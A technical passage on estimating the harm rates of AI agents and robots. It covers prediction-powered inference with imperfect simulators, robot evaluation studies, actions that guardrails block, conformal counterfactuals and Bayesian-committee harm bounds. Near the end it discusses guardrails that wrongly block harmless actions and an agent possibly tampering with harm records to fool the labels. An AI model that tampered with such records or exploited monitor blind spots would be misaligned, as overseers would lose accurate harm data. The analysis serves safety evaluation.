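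### When simulation makes the estimate more precise

With a very large number of simulations, the variance of the PPI estimate is about σ²_d/n, where σ²_d is the variance of the differences between real and simulated outcomes. Using the real trials alone, it is σ²_Y/n, where σ²_Y is the variance of the real outcomes. Simulation therefore helps only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes do. In the example, σ²_d is 0.0484 and σ²_Y is 0.0564.

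When harm is rare, PPI gives a more precise estimate than real trials alone as long as more than about half of the simulated harms also happen in reality. In the example, three out of four did. The variance of the real outcomes is close to the share of cases with real harm, and the variance of the differences is close to the share of cases in which reality and the simulator disagree. Harms that the simulator misses count in both shares, so the second is smaller when the simulator's correct predictions of harm outnumber its false alarms.

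A simulator that fails this test makes plain PPI worse than ignoring it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulated outcomes a weight, λ:

(average real outcome) + λ × (simulated average over the N cases − simulated average over the n pairs)

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the real trials, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The best λ is Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) σ²_f), which is about 0.69 in the example. An uninformative simulator gets a weight near zero, so in large samples the weighted estimate is essentially never worse than an estimate from the real trials alone.

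The benefit of simulation depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. With the best weight and many simulations, the variance is σ²_Y(1 − ρ²)/n. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive the planning rule that simulation reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction of about ρ². They also point out that no method that is unbiased in large samples can use these predictions to reduce the variance by a fraction larger than ρ².

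In the example, ρ² is about 0.17. Even with unlimited simulations, the standard error would be 1.53 points, so simulation can never reduce it by more than about 42 extra real trials would. For rare harm, ρ² is roughly the share of simulated harms that are real multiplied by the share of real harms that the simulator reproduces, which in this example is 3/4 × 3/12. A simulator that misses three quarters of real harms can therefore save at most about a quarter of the real trials, even if it never gives a false alarm.

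### Calibration error in each band

To check a world model's probabilities, a developer can apply PPI separately to each band of predictions, for example from 1% to 3%. The quantity to estimate is now the calibration gap, which is the average of Y − p, where p is the predicted probability of harm. Replacing Y by Y − p and f by f − p gives

(1/N) Σ (f(Xⱼ) − pⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

where both sums cover only cases in the band. The predictions cancel in the second term, so the rectifier is the same as before.

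Suppose the world model had rated all the cases in the example at 2%. Simulation alone would give a gap of zero, and the model would appear calibrated. PPI would give a gap of four percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 7.1, which would show that the model understates the risk.

Estimating a separate harm rate for each band takes many real trials. If the developer spread 200 pairs evenly over ten bands, a band with a 6% harm rate would have a standard error of about five points. The developer would do better to concentrate the pairs in the bands next to the guardrail's limit, where an error changes decisions. The developer may choose how many pairs each band gets, as long as they are selected at random within each band.

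Averaging the absolute gaps into a single expected calibration error also tends to overstate miscalibration, because chance errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. With a standard error of five points, a perfectly calibrated band would still show an absolute gap of about four points on average. Reporting a signed gap with an interval for each band avoids this.

### SureSim on real robots

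*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied PPI to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. Its method, SureSim, estimates a policy's average score on a scale from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success), and the same calculation would work for harm.

The researchers collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For each paired trial, they placed the object in the same position in reality and in a physics simulator. A single simulated attempt is a noisy match for a real one, so they averaged 20 simulated attempts with starting points within a 2 cm square around the real starting point. They ran the extra simulations on up to about 2,100 other objects.

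They tested a diffusion policy, which had learned to move only a tomato, and π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Each test used 60 paired trials and 90% intervals. In the diffusion test, the real-world result in each pair was the average of five attempts with one object.

| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Benefit over real trials alone |
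|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Interval width falls from 0.187 to 0.16; over 25% of real trials saved |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% of real trials saved |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the diffusion test, the interval became 14% narrower. With these variances, the large-sample formula would give a reduction of about a quarter. SureSim gains less because it uses a more conservative interval that is valid for any number of trials, which seems a sensible trade with only 60 trials.

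The researchers reused their simulated objects to reach 50,000 simulations for π0 with four starting positions, but SureSim's interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000. The remaining width came from the 60 differences.

The last test is the most relevant to harm, because a robot that rarely causes harm also produces real scores that hardly vary. π0 almost always succeeded from the three easier positions, so the simulator had little variation to predict. The simulated scores varied for other reasons, which made the differences between real and simulated scores twice as variable as the real scores.

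### Extra objects from another collection

SureSim's guarantee requires the paired cases and the extra simulated cases to come from the same distribution. These experiments did not meet that requirement, because the paired objects were the toys in the laboratory and the extra ones came from RoboCASA, an online repository of 3D models. The researchers removed models with no counterpart among the real objects and showed that the simulated scores for the two sets had similar distributions. They acknowledge that a proper test would need thousands of real objects with matching 3D models, which do not yet exist.

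This mismatch can bias the estimate. For π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The average real score was 0.825, but the formula lowers the estimate to about 0.78, on the assumption that the paired objects were unusually easy. If the RoboCASA objects are simply harder, this adjustment introduces an error that neither the rectifier nor more simulations can remove.

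The researchers also adjusted the simulator's lighting to maximize the policy's score in simulation. This is less of a concern because any inflation in the simulated scores cancels if it affects paired and extra cases equally.

The true average score on the real robot is unknown, so Badithela and colleagues could not check whether their intervals contained it. Instead, they treated one version of the simulator as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulator. They computed the "true" score from 400 held-out cases, and SureSim's intervals reached the required coverage. This tests the statistical procedure but not whether toys and RoboCASA objects are interchangeable. The test was also easy, since the two versions had a correlation of about 0.97.

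### Control variates and small samples

The same test included a method based on control variates, an older name for reducing an estimate's variance with a correlated quantity. This method uses the paired trials to choose the weight on the simulated scores and to estimate the variance, then builds an interval with Chebyshev's inequality. The inequality requires the true variance or an upper bound on it, but an estimate from a small sample can be too low.

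The method's coverage got worse as the researchers added simulations. The same problem appeared in artificial data with 100 pairs and a known average. In most settings where the control-variate intervals were narrower than SureSim's, they missed the true value too often. The exception was at 99% confidence, where they were narrower and still valid. A developer with real data can't tell whether the narrower intervals are valid.

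PPI++ carries a similar risk when the developer estimates λ from the same few pairs, because its guarantee holds only for large samples. The estimate stays exactly unbiased if the developer fixes λ in advance or chooses it from separate pairs.

### MetaFine and X4Val

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes PPI in MetaFine, a framework for evaluating robots on precise tasks. A laboratory scans its workspace with a phone to build a simulated copy, and MetaFine specifies which cases to run in both the real workspace and the copy. The researchers tested this with a robot arm that had to grasp an E-shaped object. For each of two policies, they ran 1,000 simulations, three sets of 20 paired trials, and 300 real trials as a reference.

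| Policy | Reference from 300 real trials | Real trials alone, three sets of 20 | PPI, three sets of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.0% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| π0 | 60.3% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

The standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6 for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. Xu and colleagues conclude that PPI makes small hardware tests much more stable, but their paired outcomes do not support this. For π0.5, reality and simulation disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, so the differences have a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes. Plain PPI with 20 pairs should then have a standard error of about 12.5 points, compared with 10.4 for real trials alone. For π0, the two variances are about equal, at 0.25 and 0.24. Three sets are too few to show a gain when the paired outcomes are evidence against one. For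 both policies, the average of all 60 real trials was also slightly closer to the reference than the average PPI estimate.

Exact pairs are often impossible to create, a problem that Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) address in *X4Val*. In their block-stacking experiment, for example, they could not measure the real blocks' positions precisely enough to copy them into the simulator. X4Val instead trains a neural network to predict the real outcome from a description of the starting situation. The network can learn from simulations, older versions of the policy or data from other places. Its prediction replaces the simulated outcome in the PPI formula, and cross-fitting ensures that no real label is used to correct predictions from a network trained on that label. The real labels and the unlabelled situations must still come from the deployment population.

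In one test, the researchers estimated the average planning error of a driving policy in Germany, using earlier evaluations from the United States and 86,848 unlabelled German situations. The variance fell by 15% to 20% compared with using the German evaluations alone. In another test, they evaluated a new driving policy with 200 labelled trials and 1,000 from each of five earlier versions. The variance fell by 38.4%, which makes an interval about 22% narrower. The "real" outcomes in this test came from a driving simulator, so the test shows that old evaluations can help with a new policy, but it is not evidence about real roads. X4Val also reduced the variance in the block-stacking experiment, which used 100 real attempts.

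With only 257 unlabelled situations in the second driving test, a related method without a weight had a variance 2.8 times that of the estimate from the labelled trials alone. Choosing the weight from the data instead made the variance about 34% lower than that of the labelled-only estimate. The average prediction over so few situations was very uncertain, and the unweighted method added all of that uncertainty to the estimate.

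### Why rare harm defeats the method

Suppose a developer runs n real trials and sees no harm. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 200 harmless trials, the rate could still be 1.5%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without harm.

Simulations cannot lower this bound unless the developer already has reason to trust the simulator. The real harm rate equals the simulated rate, plus the share of cases where the simulator misses a real harm, minus the share where it shows a harm that does not really happen. Running more simulations estimates the simulated rate more precisely, but only the paired trials can reveal missed harms. If n pairs contain no missed harms, the share of cases with one could still be as high as 3/n.

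The usual PPI formula doesn't account for this uncertainty. If none of the 200 pairs shows harm in reality or in the simulator, every difference is zero, and so is their estimated variance. With a simulated harm rate of 0.1% in 10,000 cases, the formula gives a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.16%, although the real rate could be about ten times the upper limit. An interval that is valid for small samples, like SureSim's, avoids this false precision but is much wider.

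Even when the real trials include some harm, simulation helps less as harm becomes rarer. Suppose a simulator shows 90% of real harms and gives a false alarm in 0.5% of harmless cases. By Chen and colleagues' formulas for yes-or-no outcomes, ρ² is 0.84 when the real harm rate is 10%, so simulation could reduce the number of real trials needed by 84%. When the harm rate is 0.1%, ρ² is 0.14. The simulator is just as accurate, but about 85% of the harms it shows are now false alarms because there are so many more harmless cases. At that rate, PPI without a weight would have about five times the variance of an estimate from the real trials alone.

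A developer can instead use the simulator to choose where to run the real trials, and correct for the unequal selection with weights. Suppose the simulator shows harm in 2% of patches, and the developer runs 100 of 200 real trials on those. This gives a good estimate of how many of the simulated harms are real, but a looser upper bound on the harm that the simulator misses. If the 100 trials on the other 98% of patches find no harm, that bound is about 2.9% of all patches, compared with 1.5% if all 200 trials had been a uniform random sample without any harm.

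## Actions that were never taken

Weights can correct for unequal selection only among cases that had some chance of a real trial, and a guardrail removes that chance for every action it blocks. Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions. The guardrail allows 9,000, of which 90 (1%) cause harm. It blocks the other 1,000, so nobody observes what they would have done.

### A harm rate between 0.9% and 10.9%

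If none of the blocked actions would have caused harm, the harm rate for all 10,000 actions is 90/10,000, or 0.9%. If all of them would have, it is 1,090/10,000, or 10.9%. The range is ten percentage points wide because the guardrail blocked 10% of the actions, and recording more outcomes from allowed actions cannot narrow it.

The rectifier from the previous section does not fill the gap either. Suppose a simulator shows harm in 0.4% of the allowed actions and 20% of the blocked ones. On the allowed actions the rectifier is 0.6 percentage points, but nothing implies that the simulator's error is the same on the blocked ones. The guardrail separated the two groups by predicted harm, so they probably differ in the features that matter most. Any narrower range therefore needs an assumption:

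| Assumption about the 1,000 blocked actions | Harm rate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| They are at least as risky as the allowed ones | 1.0% to 10.9% |
| At most 30% would have caused harm | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| The simulator's 20% is off by at most 10 points | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| The simulator's 20% is exactly right | 2.9% |

The gap is worse for calibration than the overall range suggests, because every prediction above the 5% limit lacks a real label. If all 1,000 blocked actions were harmless, the log would be the same, and the operator would never learn that the guardrail was too strict.

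Even a perfect record of everything that happened would not determine what an untried action would do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) construct two world models of a medical decision with two treatments. Both models give the same probabilities for blood pressure and outcome under each treatment. They then introduce a drug, absent from the data, that fixes every patient's blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment then succeeds for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%, so the best choice is reversed.

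### Releasing a few blocked actions at random

The operator can get real labels by letting some blocked actions through at random. Suppose the guardrail releases each blocked action with probability 5%, and 10 of the 50 it releases cause harm. Each released action represents 20 blocked ones, because 1/0.05 = 20, so the estimate for the blocked group is 200 harms. The estimated harm rate for all 10,000 actions is then (90 + 200)/10,000, or 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 4.1%. This method, inverse-probability weighting, needs no assumption about the simulator or the world model, because the released actions are chosen at random.

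Releasing the actions in this example causes ten real harms. That may be acceptable if each is a short outage that engineers can reverse, but not if it is an injury or a permanent loss of customer data. An operator can reduce the harm by releasing riskier actions less often, but this makes the estimate noisier. If an action had a 1% chance of release, a single harm counts as 100 and adds a percentage point to the overall rate.

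Some actions will be too dangerous to release. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) explains that the weights require overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of receiving the treatment, which here is release. If 100 of the 1,000 blocked actions have no chance of release, their outcomes stay unknown, and the range for the overall rate remains at least one percentage point wide. Engineers can try those actions on a test server or a laboratory robot, but the labels then describe outcomes in the test rather than in real use.

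### Reweighting past decisions

Past decisions sometimes supply outcomes without new releases. Before the guardrail existed, engineers may have approved some actions of the kind it now blocks. Let T be 1 if an action went ahead and 0 if it did not, let X be its recorded features, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the outcomes with and without the action. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that an action with features x went ahead. Giving each completed action the weight 1/e(x) recovers the harm rate for all proposed actions if overlap holds and there are no hidden causes:

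(Y(1), Y(0)) ⟂ T | X

Unconfoundedness means that, among actions with the same recorded features, the decision to proceed was unrelated to what would happen. A guardrail with a fixed limit breaks the overlap condition by design, since e(x), the probability that an action with features x is taken, is zero above the limit. Human approval usually leaves some overlap, but people act on information that the log omits, which can violate unconfoundedness.

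Suppose engineers reviewed 1,000 similar patches and mostly approved those for servers with a recent backup:

| | Approved | Rejected | Harm rate if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent backup | 450 | 50 | 2% |
| No recent backup | 50 | 450 | 20% |

The approved patches caused 9 + 10 = 19 harms in 500 deployments, a rate of 3.8%. Deploying all 1,000 patches would have caused 110 harms, a rate of 11%. If the log omits backups, every patch seems to have had a 50% chance of approval, so weighting leaves the estimate at 3.8%. If the log includes backups, the weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, which give the correct total of 9/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 110 harms.

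Nobody can tell from the log whether such a cause exists. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) calls the assumption that there is none "fundamentally untestable with observed data". Random release guarantees that the assumption holds, so 50 random releases can be more useful than 500 chosen ones.

### Prediction sets for untaken actions

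Lei and Candès use the same weights in conformal prediction. To cover the outcomes of actions that did not go ahead, they give each completed calibration case the weight (1 − e(x))/e(x). The weight is 1/9 for a kind of action that went ahead 90% of the time and 9 for a kind that went ahead 10% of the time. They then compute the threshold from the weighted scores, as in the procedure described earlier for simulated cases.

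If actions were selected at random with known probabilities, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of labels and any world model. If the weights are estimated, the guaranteed coverage drops by at most half their average error, with weights scaled so that the true ones average 1. Under the no-hidden-causes condition, coverage is also approximately right in large samples if either the propensity scores or the predicted ranges of outcomes are accurate.

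Lei and Candès tested the method in eight simulated settings with 1,000 cases each, and coverage was almost exactly the 95% target in all of them. A popular Bayesian method had coverage below the target where the noise varied between cases. These tests gave every case a 25% to 50% chance of treatment and contained no hidden causes, so they were much easier than working from a guardrail's log. Where e(x) is zero, as it is for blocked actions, the procedure returns an infinite interval. For a harm prediction, that means a set with both outcomes, and the guarantee holds only because the set includes every possible outcome.

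Later methods relax individual conditions. Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, obtain finite-sample guarantees for the results of interventions when the common causes are recorded. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) handles causes that are recorded in the training data but not measured in deployment, such as a backup status that is in the old log but unavailable to the guardrail. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) enlarges the calibration set with outcomes sampled from any pretrained model, possibly a language model. These samples only approximate the true outcomes, which makes coverage harder to guarantee. If an operator drew them from the world model under test, the labels would again be self-generated.

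### Assuming a limit on hidden causes

An operator who suspects a hidden cause can assume a limit on its strength. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) expresses this limit as a number Γ of at least 1. Knowing the hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds that an action goes ahead by at most Γ. In the backup example, the odds of approval are 1 to 1 for someone who sees only the log, 9 to 1 with a backup and 1 to 9 without, so Γ is 9.

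They prove that any outcome is then between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely among rejected cases as among approved cases with the same features. The harm rate for rejected patches therefore lies between 0.4% and 34%, and the overall rate for all 1,000 lies between 2.1% and 19%, which includes the true rate of 11%. An operator who had assumed Γ = 2 would have put the overall rate at no more than 5.7%.

Prediction sets grow quickly under the same assumption. For each candidate threshold, the method gives the scores at or below it their lowest possible weights and the scores above it their highest. Suppose there are 99 approved patches, each with a 50% chance of approval, and α is 0.05. Without hidden causes, the threshold for rejected patches is the 95th smallest score. At Γ = 2 it is the 99th, and at Γ = 3 no score is high enough, so every set contains both outcomes. In simulations with Γ up to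 5, the method always reached its target coverage, while the version that ignored hidden causes fell short.

The log does not determine Γ, so Jin and colleagues also report how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In data on a programme to change students' attitudes to learning, the evidence that the programme helped the individual student still held at a Γ of 2 for 7.2% of students. For a blocked action, an auditor could similarly report the smallest Γ at which the prediction set includes "harm". This is more informative than a set built on one assumed value of Γ, though readers still have to judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible.

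*Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding* (Chen, 2024) combines a large observational record with a small amount of data from randomised trials, which avoids having to assume a limit. To collect the randomised data, a guardrail would again have to release some actions at random.

### Such cases and this very case

The report so far covers what happens when someone takes an action in a certain kind of case. After an incident, or after a block that annoyed a customer, people often want to know what would have happened in that particular case. Random release only shows what happens in that kind of case, because the action is either taken or not taken in each one, never both.

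Suppose an operator randomly deploys or withholds a security patch. An outage follows in 6% of cases with the patch and 5% of cases without it, since the old bug can also bring a server down. Withholding the patch might prevent an outage in 1% of cases and never cause one, or it might prevent an outage in 6% of cases and cause one in a different 5%. Both possibilities produce the same two rates in a trial of any size. They differ in how the outcomes with and without the patch combine within a single case, and only one of those outcomes can be observed.

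An operator only needs to know how often harm occurs in such cases to calibrate harm probabilities. The outcome of a particular case matters when someone must explain an incident or assign blame. A model that predicts that outcome needs labels that the real world does not produce.

### Counterfactuals from a rerun emulator

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) uses a simulator to obtain labels for actions that were never taken. In the experiment, a network operator asks a language model in plain words to configure a 5G base station. The model chooses settings such as the number of users and the traffic load, the network runs, and the model writes a report on speed and delay. The operator then asks what the report would have been after a different request.

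The method replays the episode with as much of the original randomness as possible. The language model's random numbers were recorded, so its part can be replayed exactly. The network's randomness was not recorded, so a neural network infers it from the observed speeds and delays. A simplified simulator then runs the new settings with the inferred randomness, and the language model reports the result.

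The "real" network is itself a program, the emulator ns-3. The researchers get the true counterfactual by rerunning it under the new request with the same random seed, which keeps the random variation in users' signal and traffic the same. In 100 test cases, the simplified simulator's replay had an average error in speed of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of ns-3 under the new request with a different seed. The replay was more accurate because it estimates what would have happened in the particular case, whereas a fresh run has different random variation and so shows only what happens in similar cases.

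The method can also produce a set of reports that contains a correct one with a chosen probability. Its calibration procedure uses pairs of requests for which the rerun emulator has supplied the true counterfactual report:

1. For each pair, generate candidate reports one at a time, each with newly inferred network randomness.
2. Keep a candidate if its quality score is high enough and it differs enough from those already kept. Stop when the best score passes a limit. These rules have three adjustable thresholds.
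3. For each combination of thresholds, count the pairs for which an AI judge finds no kept report that matches the true one.
4. Calculate how likely so few misses would be if the true miss rate were ε, the highest rate the user accepts. Retain the combination only if this probability is very small, after allowing for the number of combinations tried.
5. Among the retained combinations, choose one that gives small sets and wastes few candidates. If none remains, give no answer.

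With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the chosen combination misses in at most a fraction ε of cases. The test is strict enough that with 150 pairs, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, a combination passes only if it misses at most 8 pairs, even when it is the only one tested.

The researchers randomly split 300 pairs into equal calibration and test sets, repeating this 50 times. The average miss rate closely followed the chosen ε, whereas drawing a fixed number of candidates gave too many misses or more candidates than needed. At ε = 50%, the miss rate stayed just below the target with anywhere from 5 to 100 calibration pairs. Using more pairs mainly reduced the number of wasted candidates.

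Farzaneh and colleagues also varied the simplified simulator over four levels of realism, from signal loss with distance alone to the same signal model as the emulator. Errors in speed and delay fell with each increase in realism, most sharply between the low and middle levels. The AI judge also preferred the replayed reports more often, and the procedure needed fewer extra candidates. The researchers did not report coverage by level, but the guarantee does not depend on the simulator's realism, because the labels come from the emulator. A poor simulator leads to more candidates or to no answer.

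Nobody can rerun a past period on a live network with the same radio interference and different settings, so the calibration set would have no labels and the guarantee would not apply. An operator could calibrate on the emulator instead, but the guarantee would then cover only the emulator.

### A harm bound from many theories

A different response to missing outcomes is to consider many theories of the world and take the pessimistic ones seriously. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The highest harm probability that any member gives is then at least as high as the true one. Since some members are much less plausible than others, the paper limits the committee:

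1. Give each theory a prior probability, and update it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.
2. Rank the theories by their updated, or posterior, probability.
3. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the miscoverage level.)
4. Use the highest harm probability among the kept theories as the bound.

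If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is never below the true harm probability for any action at any time. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior never increases on average. The probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is therefore at most δ, and as long as it doesn't, the true theory stays on the committee.

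Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 8% and 2% and give an action harm probabilities of 1%, 30% and 90%. The posterior-weighted average is 5.1%. With α = 0.05, the committee contains the first two theories and the bound is 30%. With α = 0.01, it contains all three and the bound is 90%. α may need to be much smaller still. If the true theory had a prior of 1% and δ were 5%, α would have to be below 0.0005, and in practice nobody knows the true theory's prior.

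The paper has a simpler result for independent observations from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability has a harm probability at least as high as the true one. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

The committee bound does not require independent observations, so it still holds when a guardrail determines which outcomes are observed. But if two theories make the same predictions about allowed actions and different predictions about blocked ones, their relative weights never change, because no observation favours either. If the pessimistic theory has enough weight, it stays on the committee and the blocked actions stay blocked, even if they are harmless. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems.

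In the experiment, an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 steps, and an explosion ends the episode if a reward is too high. The true rule is always one of the 1,024 that the guardrail considers, so the premise holds by construction. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With α near one, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as averaging over the theories.

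The bound can fail completely if the true theory is not on the list. The robot arm from an earlier section drops 0.1% of ordinary boxes and 40% of heavy ones, and one box in 500 is heavy. Suppose every theory assumes a single drop rate for all boxes. After 100,000 movements and about 180 drops, the posterior settles close to 0.18%. Even with α at one in a million, the bound for a heavy box stays below 0.3%. More data only concentrates the posterior more tightly around the wrong figure. About 80 of the 180 drops in the log involve the 200 heavy boxes, so an engineer who sorted the drops by box weight would see the problem, but Bayes' rule cannot assign probability to a theory that is not on the list.

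The labels also have to record harm itself. As long as recording works, a theory of when harm occurs makes the same predictions as a theory of when someone records it. If an AI judge starts to miss outages, the evidence favours the theory of recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay on the committee until recording first fails. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

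### The threshold in *Safety from Honesty*

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper on Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues, keeps the premise that at least one causal model in the class it considers is correct. To support this premise, the paper allows any statement or program to be a theory and gives shorter ones more prior weight. Its safety theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

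The guardrail compares two estimates of the probability of harm, one if the system releases an output and one if it withholds it. It withholds the output if release would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold. The paper doesn't specify the threshold. A threshold of 0.69 would block any output that at least doubles the odds of harm, so it would block one that raises the risk from one in a million to one in 10,000 but allow one that raises it from 30% to 45%. An operator who wants to keep the total risk below 5% needs a separate limit.

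Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten outputs each raised the log-odds by 0.5 and the effects accumulated, a risk of 0.01% would grow to about 1.5% without triggering the threshold. The paper therefore treats the safety of a whole deployment as an additional condition to check or assume. It also assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice, which is false for an urgent security patch.

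### Are averaged theories cautious enough?

The main defence of these designs is that the posterior includes uncertainty. When the data leave a harmful mechanism in doubt, Bengio and colleagues argue, the posterior represents that doubt and the guardrail can take it into account. This is an advantage over relying on the single best model. Suppose one theory has 90% of the weight and gives a database patch a 2% chance of harm, while another has 10% of the weight and gives it a 60% chance. With a 5% limit, a guardrail that used only the first theory would allow the patch. The weighted average is 7.8%, so a guardrail that uses both theories blocks it, and needs no outcomes from blocked patches to do so.

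The defence fails when the theories share the error. If every theory gives the patch a 2% chance, so does the average, and their agreement looks like confidence. World models that learned from the same simulator can easily share an error, because their training included none of the hazards the simulator omits.

If every possible program is allowed as a theory, some theory will include the missing hazard, but it may have too little weight to matter. If describing the hazard takes 20 extra bits, a prior that halves the weight for each bit gives that theory about a millionth of the weight of the simpler theory without the hazard. Until relevant data arrive, it adds at most about 0.0001 percentage points to the average. The committee bound could include it only if α were so small that many other far-fetched theories were included too, and the guardrail might then block nearly everything.

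If the theories all overestimate an action's risk, the guardrail blocks the action every time, so nobody ever gets a real label that could correct them. When they all underestimate the risk, the guardrail allows the action, and the resulting accidents eventually provide real labels.
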